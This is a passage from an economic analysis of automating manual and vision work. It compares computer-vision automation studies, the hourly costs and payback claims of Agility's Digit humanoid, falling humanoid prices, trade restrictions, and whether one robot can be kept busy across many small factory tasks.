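The paper states only that the $14,400 a year a bakery with five bakers would save is far less than a system would cost, but the gap can be calculated from its other figures. Five years of those savings, discounted at 5%, are worth about $65,000 today. A full system is assumed to need $1,765,000 of engineering at the start and $242,840 a year for maintenance, or about $2.9 million over five years before any spending on data or computing. A bakery would need around 220 bakers to justify that. The paper also considers a "bare-bones" system, with free data and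 computing and a small engineering team, at $165,000 plus $122,840 a year. This comes to about $723,000 over five years, which a bakery would need about 55 bakers to justify. For the bakery with five, yearly maintenance of even the bare-bones system would cost more than eight times the yearly savings.

Svanberg and colleagues found that US firms outside farming could profitably automate tasks that account for 23% of the pay for vision work. Even with minimal costs, the share rose only to 49%. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could justify automating less than a tenth of its vision work. But if one system could do each task for the whole country, the share would be 88%.

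They also found that costs have to fall exponentially for the share of tasks worth automating to rise in equal steps, because tasks vary enormously in value. Some are worth so little to a firm that a $1,000 system wouldn't pay for itself, while others would justify spending more than $100 million. If physical tasks vary as widely, a 40% cut in the cost of a robot cell would make only a fairly small share of additional work worth automating, and costs would have to fall by a much larger factor to reach the smallest tasks.

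### Automating part of a task

Svanberg and colleagues treated automation as all or nothing. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let each firm choose how accurate a system to buy and keep people for whatever the system can't settle. They measure the labour that a system replaces by how much uncertainty it removes:

share of labour replaced = (*H*₀ − *H*ₐ) ÷ (*H*₀ − *H*ᵣ)

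Here *H*₀ is the uncertainty before anyone looks, *H*ₐ is what remains after the AI's prediction, and *H*ᵣ is what remains after an acceptable worker has looked. The share can't exceed 100%. For example, if a part is equally likely to be good or faulty, the initial uncertainty is one bit. If an acceptable worker leaves 0.2 bits and the AI leaves 0.4, the AI has removed 0.6 of the required 0.8 bits and replaces 75% of the labour.

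Li and colleagues studied the cost of accuracy by fine-tuning an image model in 80 combinations of model size, number of pictures and number of categories. Returns diminished quickly. For a task with two categories, such as good and faulty, a small system replaced about 80% of the labour. With four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times as large, the share rose to 91%. With 500 categories, the same increase raised the share from 35% to 75%. A firm may therefore do best to buy a moderately accurate system and leave the difficult cases to a person.

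Li and colleagues estimate that when each firm has to develop its own systems, 10.8% of vision work, measured by pay, is worth automating. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. The total rises to 96.7% if all firms in an industry group share a system, and to 99.6% if the whole economy does.

The paper argues that partial automation will often be the lasting outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Its results support this for firms that act alone. When firms across the economy share systems, however, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 percentage points, because many users can split the cost of the last improvements in accuracy. How long people keep part of the work therefore depends heavily on how widely firms share systems.

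The gap between 23% and 10.8% suggests that these estimates are imprecise. The two studies share several authors and use the same 420 tasks, and allowing partial automation should have raised the later estimate, other things being equal. But Li and colleagues made other changes too, such as breaking tasks into smaller judgements that may each need a separate model, which could make systems more expensive. Both studies still find that most vision work isn't worth automating for a single firm and that nearly all of it is worth automating once enough firms share the cost.

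AI has a large cost advantage over people in some vision tasks and none in others. In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate that differences in scale account for about 63% of that variation. A March 2026 draft of the paper put the share at roughly three-quarters, so the figure depends on modelling choices, but scale accounts for most of the variation in both versions. The estimate compares only tasks that computer vision could do and doesn't cover work that is too hard for any machine, so it doesn't mean that 63% of manual tasks are manual because they are small.

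Lashkari and colleagues project that falling computing costs will bring vision automation to 23% of firms by 2035. Those firms would have 60% of all employees, because larger firms reach the necessary scale first.

All of these estimates are for systems fine-tuned for a particular task, and the largest model in Li and colleagues' experiments had only 88 million parameters. Today's general AI models can answer many questions about a picture without further training, which could make automation much cheaper than either study assumed. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general models would replace specialised ones entirely, partly because they thought progress in general models would probably slow. That prediction now looks wrong. Their other reason was that much of the necessary data is private. One manufacturer they studied wanted software to recognise its own parts in customers' photographs,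 and no outside developer would have had enough pictures of them. A factory with an unusual casing could face the same problem when it buys a robot.

### What carries over to robots

The fine-tuned vision system is like a robot cell, and the general AI model is like a general-purpose robot, except that software is far easier to share than a machine.

A finished vision system costs almost nothing to copy. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a suitable processor rents for $0.34 an hour and calculated that it could classify nearly 14,000 images a second. A thousand bakeries could use one system at once, each paying a thousandth of the development cost and a little for computing. A developer can also copy a trained model to every robot of the same design, but each robot can be in only one plant at a time.

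Suppose a developer spends $1 million teaching a robot to fit rubber feet to casings, and a thousand plants use the result, so each plant's share is $1,000. If the robot costs $28,000, like the arm in the previous section, and $5,000 a year to run, each plant spends $54,000 over five years to replace $52,500 of labour. Even with such a small share of the development cost, the plant loses money because the robot works only 350 hours a year. To lower the hardware cost per hour of work, the plant has to find the robot other tasks on the same site.

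A general-purpose robot therefore makes economic sense only if many plants share the cost of teaching it and each plant spreads the cost of the machine over several tasks. The vision studies measure only sharing between users, so the jump from 10.8% to 99.6% can't serve as a forecast for physical work. A plant with one small task and no other use for the robot still wouldn't save money by automating.

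Partial automation may also save less labour in physical tasks than in classifying pictures. Vision software can send pictures it can't classify to someone in an office who handles unclear cases from many sites. But when a robot drops a casing behind a bench, steering it remotely may not be enough to retrieve the casing. Someone has to be nearby to pick it up or the robot must wait, so automating 90% of a physical task could save much less than 90% of the labour. The vision studies also cover only the judgement in a task. A camera might spot the bakery's spoiled flour, but a baker would still have to carry it out.

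Other obstacles to sharing systems among firms do apply to robots. Svanberg and colleagues point out that a system built for one version of a task may fail on another, that firms may refuse to release their data, and that a supplier must persuade customers one at a time. They cite a report that sellers of business software close as few as 20% of their deals. In their simulations, substantial automation came within a decade when the reach of shared systems grew by 20% a year, but took decades when it grew by 5%. Robots with the same cost advantage would probably spread no faster, since each customer also needs a delivery, a safety check and floor space.

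### How much manual work comes in small tasks

The value of a shared robot depends on how many hours of physical work are in small tasks that it can do. None of the vision studies can provide that number, and even their hours for vision tasks are estimates. Svanberg et al. and Li et al. both divide workers' time among tasks in proportion to O\*NET's ratings of how *important* each task is to an occupation.

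A task's importance is a poor guide to how long it takes. Checking that a guard is in place before starting a machine is very important but takes a few seconds. The method also tends to make tasks look as if they take similar amounts of time. Li and colleagues report that occupations in the database have 18.5 tasks on average, so an equal division would give each task about 5.4% of the worker's time. The bakery's 6% is close to that and could have been obtained without timing a baker. A real job may contain one task that fills half the day and a dozen that take minutes, which would make the choice of whether to use a robot very different.

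Employment figures don't measure the size of individual tasks. Two factories might each use 20,000 hours of manual labour a year, equivalent to about ten full-time workers. One has five tasks of 4,000 hours each that no machine can do. The other has forty tasks of 500 hours each that a robotic cell could do, but without saving enough to cover its cost. Both factories would report ten manual workers, but a robot with today's abilities, shared among tasks, might be useful only in the second.

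Indirect evidence suggests that small tasks are common. The New York Times' *Rented robots get the worst jobs and help factories keep the humans* reports that 93% of the roughly 244,000 manufacturers in the United States have fewer than 100 workers, and 75% have fewer than 20. A firm with 15 employees can hardly have many tasks that each fill several people's time. But large factories employ far more people each, so small firms account for a smaller share of working hours than of firms.

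Low use of automation is weaker evidence, because it has several possible causes. Only 11.1% of American manufacturing plants reported using robots in 2019, according to census figures in The Wall Street Journal's podcast episode *In Factories, Robots Struggle to Do What Humans Do* (2024). The other 89% might have had tasks that were too small to justify robots, too hard for them, or both. A later survey about AI rather than robots found that fewer than 23% of manufacturers had adopted any AI-related technology by 2021. Technology Policy Institute's *AI productivity and uptake in firms* (2026) lists the main barriers they named as cost and a lack of clear uses and skills. Cost fits the explanation that the tasks were too small, but a manager might also call a system too expensive because it can't do enough of the job.

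A direct measurement would require observers to record the hours each manual task takes at a sample of sites. Engineers would then need to judge which of those tasks an existing machine could do, and at what cost. The observers would also need to record when each task is done, because one robot can't do eight small tasks that all have to be done at nine in the morning.

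## What an hour of robot work costs

Even if a plant has enough small tasks to share a robot among, the robot saves money only if an hour of its work costs less than an hour of a worker's time. In the invented plant, that is $30. The cost of a robot hour is

hourly cost = (purchase + deployment + years of use × yearly running costs) ÷ (years of use × useful hours a year)

*Deployment* is the one-time cost of delivering the robot and setting it up on site, much like the integration cost of a robot cell. Running costs cover software, maintenance and energy. Useful hours are the robot's utilisation and exclude time spent charging, waiting or broken. A plant that could resell the robot would subtract the proceeds. The venture investor Sankar (2026) points out in *Agility Robotics* that first-generation humanoids have no resale market yet, so the calculations below assume no resale value.

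Most of a robot's costs stay the same however much it works. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) gives the example of a $90,000 robot that lasts five years. At 2,000 hours a year, the purchase price comes to $9 an hour, and maintenance and other expenses might bring the total to about $12. At 1,000 hours a year, the purchase price alone comes to $18 an hour.

### Why published figures range from $2 to more than $35

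Minevich compares three figures for the cost of a robot hour: $2 from the consultancy Roland Berger, $10 to $12 from JPMorgan, and more than $35 from reports on early industrial deployments.

According to Minevich, the $2 an hour covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance, but not the machine itself. The figure is also a forecast. Roland Berger's press release *Labor for 2 dollars per hour* (2026) describes it as a running cost that humanoids could reach "in the future".

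The date is the more important of these two differences. The underlying study, Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), projects that an advanced humanoid will sell for $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035. A $25,000 price spread over five years of single shifts would add $2.50 an hour, so the total would still be under $5. A Digit, which costs about $200,000, would add about $20 an hour on the same schedule.

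JPMorgan's figure of $10 to $12 an hour is close to the one in Minevich's example, which includes the cost of the machine and assumes it works a full shift every day. The figures above $35 come from deployments where robots work few hours and people supervise them closely.

All three figures are costs per hour of robot time, and a robot may produce less in an hour than a person does. JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker, which would double the cost of the work. Until a later section covers speed, the calculations treat a robot's hour and a person's hour as equal, which favours the robot.

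### Agility's prices for Digit

The most detailed public prices come from Agility Robotics, the American company whose Digit robot moves totes in a Georgia warehouse. Agility went public by merging with a listed shell company, which first had to file a document with the US securities regulator setting out Agility's finances and the income it expected from each robot. The merger closed on 4 November 2026 and raised about $465 million before expenses (Rojas, 2026, *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*).

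The prices are for Digit 5, a new version that Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026) describes as general-purpose. A customer can buy the robot or rent it. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, gives the terms:

| | Purchase | Rental |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for deployment | $25,000 for deployment |
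| Each year | $36,000 for software and maintenance | $102,000 ($8,500 a month), including software and maintenance |
| Total over five years | $400,000 | $535,000 |

Dividing each total by the useful hours gives the hourly cost:

| Useful hours a year | Purchase | Rental |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift, five days a week) | $40.00 | $53.50 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | $20.00 | $26.75 |
| 6,200 (about 120 hours a week) | $12.90 | $17.26 |

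Neither total includes electricity, but adding it would make little difference. Charging a Digit costs about $0.50 an hour, according to the website Live in the Future.

A purchased Digit breaks even with labour at $30 an hour if it works about 2,700 hours a year, and a rented one if it works about 3,600. The eight tasks in the invented plant take 2,800 hours a year. A purchased Digit that could do all of them as fast as people do would save the plant about $4,000 a year on a labour bill of $84,000, while a rented one would lose money. If the purchased robot did only a single 350-hour task, it would cost $229 an hour.

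The $400,000 total also leaves out the cost of tying up money. With the 15% return over five years that an earlier section applied to robot cells, the purchased robot has to save about $101,600 a year instead of $80,000, which raises the break-even to nearly 3,400 hours.

The result also depends on the wage. Agility compares Digit with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour, while Sankar's estimate for warehouse labour is lower. The median wage for American labourers who move materials by hand was about $18.38 an hour in May 2025. Adding benefits and payroll taxes, or an agency's markup, brings it to between $24 and $28. At $26, a purchased Digit must work almost 3,100 hours a year to break even, without earning any return on the money invested.

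### What a renter pays for

Renting a Digit for five years costs $135,000 more than buying one, but the customer pays $195,000 less at the start. A customer who keeps the robot for all five years is in effect borrowing that $195,000 at an interest rate of more than 20% a year.

But unlike a lender, Agility keeps ownership of the robot, so it bears the loss if the machine wears out early or a better model makes it obsolete. Over three years, renting costs $331,000 and buying costs $328,000. A company that doubts the robot will be useful for longer than that is therefore better off renting, provided that Agility lets it end the contract after three years.

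A customer who rents a robot still bears the risk of having too little work for it. The monthly fee is fixed, as Sankar notes, so the customer pays $8,500 whether the robot works one shift or three. On one shift, the fee alone comes to about $49 an hour. Sankar estimates that a customer needs roughly 330 hours of work a month, or about two shifts, for the fee to match the cost of labour. Customers with less work than that would have little reason to renew, and Agility would then have to find another use for a robot it had expected to rent out for five years.

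A fee for each completed task would move this risk to the supplier, which would earn nothing while the robot stood idle. Minevich recommends this kind of contract, in which the customer buys work rather than equipment. It would suit a plant with irregular small tasks much better than a fixed fee, although the supplier would presumably charge more per task to cover the idle time.

There is little evidence of what independent customers will pay. Agility reports more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5, but GeekWire found in the fine print that the whole sum comes from one three-year contract for 1,000 robots and depends on Agility meeting milestones. That works out to about $100,000 per robot per year, close to the listed rental price. However, the customer is a related party, meaning it has other ties to Agility, and it receives rights to buy Agility shares as the robots go into service.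 *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), from the Chinese business site 钛媒体, notes that these rights may count as a discount.

The only completed sale with a published price has the same weakness. An investor in Agility bought five robots for $210,000 each, according to Sankar.

### The claim that Digit pays for itself in 1.1 years

Agility told investors in June 2026 that a customer could recover the purchase price of a Digit in about 1.1 years. *一台人形机器人，到底要工作多久才能回本？* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reconstructs the calculation. Agility assumes that the robot works about 120 hours a week, or 6,200 hours a year, and replaces $30.50 of labour each hour. It would therefore replace about $189,000 of labour in the first year, and dividing the $200,000 price by that amount gives about 1.1 years.

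This compares the labour saved with the price of the robot alone. It omits the $20,000 for deployment and the $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Including them gives

payback in years = $220,000 ÷ (hours a year × labour cost − $36,000)

The table shows the result for three schedules, at Agility's labour cost and at the middle of Sankar's range:

| Useful hours a year | Labour at $30.50 | Labour at $26 |
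|---|---|---|
| 6,200 | 1.4 years | 1.8 years |
| 4,000 | 2.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 2,000 | 8.8 years | 13.8 years |

The missing costs add about four months to Agility's figure, but the schedule matters far more. On a single shift, the labour saved exceeds the yearly service fee by only $25,000, so the customer would need 8.8 years to recover the initial $220,000, longer than the five years Agility assumes the robot will last.

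Few plants could get 120 hours of useful work a week from a robot. A plant that runs day and night from Monday to Friday is open for 120 hours, and the robot has to spend some of them charging. 钛媒体 reports that Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and then charges for about nine minutes. At that rate it would spend almost 11 of the 120 hours charging, so the plant would have to run into the weekend to get 120 hours of work from it.

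The previous version, Digit 4, could not have kept to this schedule because it needs about an hour of charging for every two hours of work, which limits it to 16 hours a day, or 112 a week. Agility's model therefore depends on the new battery system. The company is targeting more than 20 working hours a day for Digit 5 (Ticong, 2026, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*). Agility first planned to launch the robot at the end of 2026. It now expects to deliver it to early customers in the first half of 2027 and start general sales in late 2027 or early 2028, so no customer has yet tested that target over a year of work.

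Existing robots appear to work much less. Agility's robots had logged 65,000 hours at nine customer sites by May 2026. Assuming each site had three to five robots for one to two years, 钛媒体 estimates that a robot worked 720 to 2,400 hours a year. The estimate is rough because the number of robots is a guess and many deployments were trials. At that level of use, an hour of work would cost $33 to $111 on Digit 5's purchase terms, which helps explain why cost figures for early deployments are so high.

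Agility also projects that a customer will save about $670,000 over five years, after paying $400,000 for the robot. Agility assumes that labour costs will rise 5% a year. If they stayed at $30.50 an hour, 31,000 hours of labour would cost $945,500 and the saving would be about $546,000. Nearly a fifth of the projected saving therefore depends on rising labour costs.

Agility's chief executive had earlier been less ambitious; she expected payback in under two years against labour at $30 an hour, according to The Robot Report. With Digit 5's full costs, a two-year payback would take about 4,900 hours of work a year, still well over two shifts.

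Customers have not confirmed either figure. The logistics company GXO, which runs the Georgia warehouse, has tried humanoids in 45 pilots. Its chief executive said in August 2026 that they had not yet produced a return on investment and probably would not for several more years, 钛媒体 reports. GXO nevertheless agreed soon afterwards to use Digit at two more sites. It may expect the robots to improve and want experience using them, so the agreement is weak evidence that the robots save money now.

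虎嗅网 looked for a project in which a company had published the price of its robots, their useful hours, the number of interventions and the money saved, and found none. BMW, for example, reported that Figure's robots ran for more than 1,250 hours at its South Carolina factory, but not what they cost or how much labour they saved.

### Lifetime, repairs and batteries

The five-year life is an assumption, and Agility's accounts give some reason to doubt it. In 2025 the company reduced the book value of its equipment by $2.8 million. That equipment, most of it robots at customers' sites, totaled $15.9 million at the end of the year. Agility did not say what had lost value. Sankar interprets the reduction to mean that some older robots went out of use before they were five years old. If so, the cause may have been rapid changes in the product more than wear, but a customer who buys a robot loses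 money either way.

If a purchased Digit lasted only three years, it would cost about $55 an hour on one shift and $27 on two, instead of $40 and $20. The break-even point would rise from 2,700 hours a year to about 3,600.

Heavy use could also shorten the robot's life. Live in the Future reports that Agility is aiming for at least 20,000 working hours, while the payback model requires 31,000. The site is a weak source, and the target is a minimum, so the robot could last longer. But a robot that worked 6,200 hours a year and failed at 20,000 would last a little over three years, and each hour would cost $16.81 instead of $12.90. More shifts lower the hourly cost only until the robot wears out; beyond that point, they mean buying its replacement sooner.

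A robot's hands may wear out sooner than the rest of the machine. Roland Berger reports that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in high-volume use. A robot that only lifts totes can use simple grippers, but one that fits rubber feet or folds leaflets will probably need something closer to fingers. Every additional $5,000 a year in repairs adds $2.50 to the hourly cost on a single shift and raises the break-even point by 167 hours a year.

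Agility's service fee may protect customers from some of these repair costs. The company charges buyers $36,000 a year for software and maintenance and expects to spend about $15,000, so it could absorb about $21,000 a year in extra costs before losing money on the service. But the $15,000 is a forecast for a robot that customers don't yet have, and Agility could raise the fee for new contracts if repairs proved expensive.

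Batteries are another uncertain expense. A Digit 5 that worked 31,000 hours in 90-minute runs would need more than 20,000 charges. Common lithium-ion batteries last from several hundred to a few thousand full charges, so the robot would need either a far more durable battery or several replacements. Roland Berger warns that charging in 30 to 60 minutes shortens a battery's life, and Digit 5 charges in about nine minutes. Agility says it is using new battery technology, which might solve the problem. If it doesn't, the fast charging that makes a 120-hour week possible would also raise the cost of each hour.

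### What it costs to make a Digit

The purchase price could fall substantially if production grows. Agility's chief financial officer told investors in October 2026 that the parts for one Digit 5 would cost about $150,000 at launch. The company aims to cut this to $75,000 when it makes 1,000 robots a year and to $30,000 when it makes 10,000. Delivering and installing a robot costs Agility another $15,000, and software and maintenance come to $75,000 over five years.

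If Agility charged customers only these costs, the robot would be much cheaper to use:

| Robots made per year | Parts for one robot | Agility's cost over five years | Cost per hour on one shift | Break-even against $30 labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | $150,000 | $240,000 | $24.00 | 1,600 hours a year |
| 1,000 | $75,000 | $165,000 | $16.50 | 1,100 hours a year |
| 10,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $12.00 | 800 hours a year |

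On the simplest test, a robot cell is justified if it has 693 hours of work a year. At the lowest cost, a Digit would need little more than that, and it would not be limited to one task. That would greatly strengthen the argument for general-purpose robots.

But Agility can't charge so little, because the table leaves out its research, sales and administration. 钛媒体 puts these at $175 million for 2026. Divided among 1,000 robots, that is $175,000 each, more than the parts would cost. Divided among 10,000, it is $17,500 each, which would raise the hourly cost in the last row from $12.00 to $13.75. Agility can therefore charge low prices only if its sales are large, which probably won't happen while prices are high. Investors may cover the losses until sales grow, as they have so far. In 2025 Agility had sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million.

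To save on parts, the company is redesigning the *actuators*, the units of motor and gears that move the joints, which make up about a quarter of the cost of parts. It also expects savings from using more standard components and getting discounts on larger orders. These are ordinary ways to cut costs, but an 80% reduction would still be a major achievement. So far the cost has risen. The parts for Digit 4 cost about $125,000, and those for Digit 5 cost more because it has extra sensors and safety computers.

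### Prices of other humanoids

Other humanoids are far cheaper than Digit. The Chinese maker Unitree launched its G1 in 2024 at $16,000 and the smaller R1 in 2025 at $5,900. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a household humanoid, at $20,000 or $499 a month. Elon Musk's target price for Tesla's Optimus is $20,000 to $30,000 once Tesla makes it in large numbers. These figures date from 2024 and 2025, so prices may have changed.

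Prices have fallen quickly across the industry. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Is robotics the next frontier for AI* cites an estimate that the cost of humanoids fell 40% between 2023 and 2024. Roland Berger reports that the cost of actuators has fallen by up to half. Makers can also take some parts directly from other industries, such as batteries and connectors from cars. But suppliers still make many components to custom designs in small numbers, and Roland Berger thinks the cost of critical systems such as actuators has to fall another 50–90% before humanoids can become widespread.

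The consultancy projects that the parts for an advanced humanoid will cost $11,000 in 2035, including $4,000 for the body's actuators. The rest of the $20,000–30,000 selling price must cover assembly, training the robot's software, overhead and profit. Even Agility's most ambitious target for parts is almost three times the projected $11,000. The consultancy also expects small, basic humanoids to cost $8,000 to $10,000 in 2035, but Unitree's R1 already sold for less in 2025.

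But the cheapest machines can't do the same work as Digit. J.P. Morgan Private Bank says humanoids in the $5,000–10,000 range look impressive in controlled demonstrations but have limited dexterity, mobility, battery life and autonomy outside them. If a plant bought one for $6,000 and it could do none of the eight tasks, the plant would have no useful hours over which to spread the price.

Cutting a robot's price lowers its hourly cost by a smaller percentage, because deployment and service still have to be paid for. Suppose a plant could buy a robot for $20,000 that worked as well as Digit and needed the same deployment and service. The total would be $220,000 over five years, or $22 an hour on one shift. That is 45% less per hour than Digit, although the machine itself is 90% cheaper. The robot would have to work about 1,470 hours a year to break even, and even a free one would have to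 work more than 1,300. At that price, customers would have more to gain from lower service fees than from even cheaper hardware.

### Restrictions on Chinese robots and parts

American plants may not be able to benefit fully from low Chinese prices. Agility Robotics testified to the US Senate's commerce committee that a Chinese humanoid was selling in the United States for less than $20,000 and continuously sent operating data to a remote server. Agility has a commercial interest in restricting a competitor that charges a tenth of its price, but the concern about data is still reasonable because a humanoid in a factory carries cameras past products, machines and people.

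US Commerce Department rules allow it to block transactions in information and communications technology from countries such as China on national security grounds. The rules can affect parts as well as finished robots. In a 2026 study, Roland Berger reported that Chinese suppliers of 13 critical humanoid components face exclusion under these rules. It estimated that such rules and export controls make critical components two to three times as expensive.

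If that increase applied to every part in Roland Berger's projected humanoid, the parts would cost $22,000 to $33,000 instead of $11,000. Agility's long-term target of $30,000 falls within that range, perhaps partly because American suppliers provide about 75% of Digit's parts. The more expensive parts would add at most $22,000 to the cost of making a robot, or $2.20 an hour over five years of single shifts.

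Losing access to cheap finished robots would matter more. A plant that had to buy a $200,000 robot instead of an equally capable $20,000 one would pay an extra $36,000 a year over five years. That adds $18 to each hour of robot work on one shift, or about $6 at 6,200 hours a year, so a ban would raise hourly costs most at plants that use their robots least.

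## Keeping one robot busy with many small tasks

At Agility's prices, a purchased Digit costs about $80,000 a year, while each task in the invented plant costs only $10,500 in labour. The robot has to take over several tasks before it saves anything, and be available when each one comes up.

### The condition for sharing a robot

A plant saves money by pooling tasks if

robot's yearly cost + yearly share of all teaching costs < labour cost per hour × total hours of the pooled tasks

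*Teaching cost* is what the plant spends on the data, engineering time and trial runs a robot needs before it can do one more task. The plant spreads this cost over the life of the task, so $5,000 of teaching for a task that lasts five years counts as $1,000 a year. The next section examines teaching cost.

Each task also has to save more than it costs to add, but this is easier than justifying a robot cell. Once the plant owns the robot and the robot has free time, adding a task costs little beyond teaching it. A 350-hour task is worth adding if teaching it costs less than $10,500 a year, while a cell for the same task would have to save enough to recover $104,000.

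The table applies the condition to tasks of 350 hours each, before any teaching costs:

| Tasks pooled | Hours a year | Robot cost per hour | Labour saved | Yearly gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | $228.57 | $10,500 | −$69,500 |
| 4 | 1,400 | $57.14 | $42,000 | −$38,000 |
| 7 | 2,450 | $32.65 | $73,500 | −$6,500 |
| 8 | 2,800 | $28.57 | $84,000 | $4,000 |
| 10 | 3,500 | $22.86 | $105,000 | $25,000 |
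| 12 | 4,200 | $19.05 | $126,000 | $46,000 |

No single task would justify the robot, and even all eight together leave a margin of only $4,000 a year. That allows $500 a year to teach each task, or $2,500 over five years. If one of the eight is too hard for the robot, the plant loses $6,500 a year. For a 15% return, the robot would have to save about $101,600 a year, which would take ten tasks.

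Each task after the eighth is worth its full $10,500, minus the cost of teaching it to the robot, so a site with a lot of varied work gains far more than one that barely breaks even. A lower robot price mainly helps smaller sites. The equally capable $20,000 robot imagined in the previous section would cost $44,000 a year, and five tasks would cover that.

### Fitting the work into the day

The table's figures hold only if the robot can do its tasks one after another at any hour. A plant that runs one eight-hour shift on 250 days is open for only 2,000 hours a year. Even a robot that never paused would replace at most $60,000 of labour in that time, $20,000 less than it costs. The plant gets 2,800 hours of work done in a single shift because several employees work on the tasks at the same time. To match that, one robot would have to keep working for more than three hours after the shift ended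 each day.

Tasks that fall due together make this worse. Suppose each of the eight tasks takes a total of 1.4 hours a day, comes up at random moments during the shift, and can't wait. The robot would have nothing to do 21% of the time, and at least two tasks would need doing 42% of the time. It would work about 1,570 hours a year and save $47,000, but people would still have to do the other 1,230 hours, or 44% of the work.

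Real tasks can usually wait longer than that. Delivered cartons can sit for a few hours, and an employee can fold leaflets into boxes a day ahead. But a drilling machine that runs out of parts stops production. The plant can give the robot more time by keeping stock between steps, though this takes up floor space and ties up money. It can also ask suppliers to deliver at quieter times, but each such change makes the robot less of a drop-in replacement.

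Moving between stations also takes time. If the robot changes tasks 20 times a day and needs three minutes each time to walk over, swap tools and find its place, it loses an hour a day, or 250 hours a year. When its schedule is full, those 250 hours displace $7,500 of work, nearly twice the yearly saving. Longer batches would mean fewer changes but more waiting and stock. A gripper that lifts cartons probably can't press in rubber feet, and four extra tools at $5,000 each, used for five years, would cost $4,000 a year and cancel the saving.

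Seasonal swings in work can also make the robot unprofitable. Suppose the tasks take 350 hours a month in the four busiest months and 175 in the other eight, for the same total of 2,800 a year. A robot that can work 250 hours a month will do only 2,400 of them. It saves $72,000, so the plant loses $8,000 and still needs people for the other 400 hours in the busiest months. Sankar sees the same danger for Agility, which could build a robot able to work 20 hours a day and then place it in warehouses that run a single shift in February.

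Some sites don't have enough work at any time of year. A firm with 15 employees pays for about 30,000 hours of work a year, and a Digit needs about 2,700 of them, or 9%. With five employees, the share is 27%. The 30,000 hours include office work, driving and skilled machining, but the robot can do only some of that work, and only one task at a time. Minevich similarly distinguishes a robot's output per hour, which laboratories can raise, from its hours of work, which only the factory floor can supply.

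Boxed Water, a drinks company in Michigan, avoids most of these problems by sharing a rented robot arm among several packing lines, where it does the same job of stacking cases on pallets. This account comes from *How Boxed Water and 2 other manufacturers solved end-of-line palletizing* (Kiosow, 2026), an article sponsored by Formic, which rents out the robots. A new case size needs only a new stacking pattern and a quick test, and Boxed Water no longer hires seasonal workers for stacking. Its busiest line has its own robot. Sharing costs little here because every line needs much the same gripper and program, unlike the eight tasks in the invented plant.

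Formic raised $50 million in October 2026 to move factory robots beyond single tasks (Dina, 2026, *Formic raises $50M to move factory robots beyond single tasks*). Its chief executive, Saman Farid, says making a robot capable and making it productive are "two very different challenges".

### Night work, rental and sharing between firms

The cheapest way to get more working hours from the robot is to run it when the building is empty. In the invented plant, it could do five tasks during the shift, which would take seven hours and leave one for charging and moving about. In the evening it could spend 4.2 hours on the other three, which might be emptying cartons, collecting the next day's kits and filling boxes with leaflets. This works only for tasks that don't depend on what people are doing at the time, and somebody has to set out the materials beforehand. If the robot drops a box in the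 evening, the work may have to wait until morning.

A plant with too little work even for that could rent a robot by the hour or day and avoid the fixed monthly fee of Agility's contracts.

China has the most active market for short rentals, and prices there have fallen fast. On one large platform, the starting price for a humanoid at a company party fell from 13,300 yuan a day in December 2025 to 3,899 yuan (about $580) in October 2026, according to *人形机器人行业迎来商业化大考* (2026), from the Chinese radio network's site 央广网. *人形机器人日租从万元跌到千元* (2026), from 杭州网, reports that Unitree's G1 rents for around 2,000 yuan ($300) a day. A supplier told the newspaper China Securities Journal, whose article 央广网 republished, that it charges about 3,000 yuan with staff included.

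Over an eight-hour day, those two G1 prices come to roughly $37 and $56 an hour, more than the $30 an hour a worker costs in the invented plant and far more than factory labour costs in China. A Beijing shop sells the same robot from 85,000 yuan, so 43 days' rent at the lower price would buy it. Part of the high rent pays for delivery, repairs and the days when nobody wants the robot. Renting still leaves the robot idle some of the time, and the rental company has to recover that cost from its customers.

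Most of these customers aren't buying manual work. Short rentals, mainly for parties, promotions and tourism, made up more than 95% of demand in January 2026, according to *机器人“时薪”暴跌七成* (2026), from the business site 财经网. Light industry accounts for about 10% of the large platform's orders. The price falls therefore reflect the fading novelty of dancing robots, and the number of companies that bought them, more than the cost of factory work.

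Longer rentals can be much cheaper. China Economic Net's *Renting robots, by the month* (2026) describes a Shanghai company, Futuring Robot, that charges 3,000 yuan a month for a household robot, about what the supplier above charges for one day of a G1 with staff. The robot costs more than 20,000 yuan to build, so the company needs about seven months of rent to recover this. It limits customers to a month at a time so that each robot is used in more homes. Its co-founder suggested that some cheap household schemes exist mainly to collect training data. Rents in such schemes may be well below the cost of providing the service.

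Robots are also rented for steady work. Open Magazine's *Renting Robots Is the Future* (2026) reports that American hospitals rent about 100 Moxi delivery robots. Hospitals suit shared robots unusually well because they are open day and night and many wards need the same kind of errand.

A robot rental operator in Shandong told 财经网 that agreements for shows usually fix the payment and the length of the performance but rarely specify who is responsible for an accident. A commentator in the same article advises business customers to specify the load, battery life, failure rate, acceptance tests and how soon a spare robot must arrive. Suppliers also offer robots by the hour or the task, with maintenance and insurance included. China Economic Net reports that two Chinese government bodies backed payment by use for humanoids in June 2026, and that a development zone in Beijing refunds 10% of the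 rent on qualifying projects. That refund would help a plant that was already close to breaking even.

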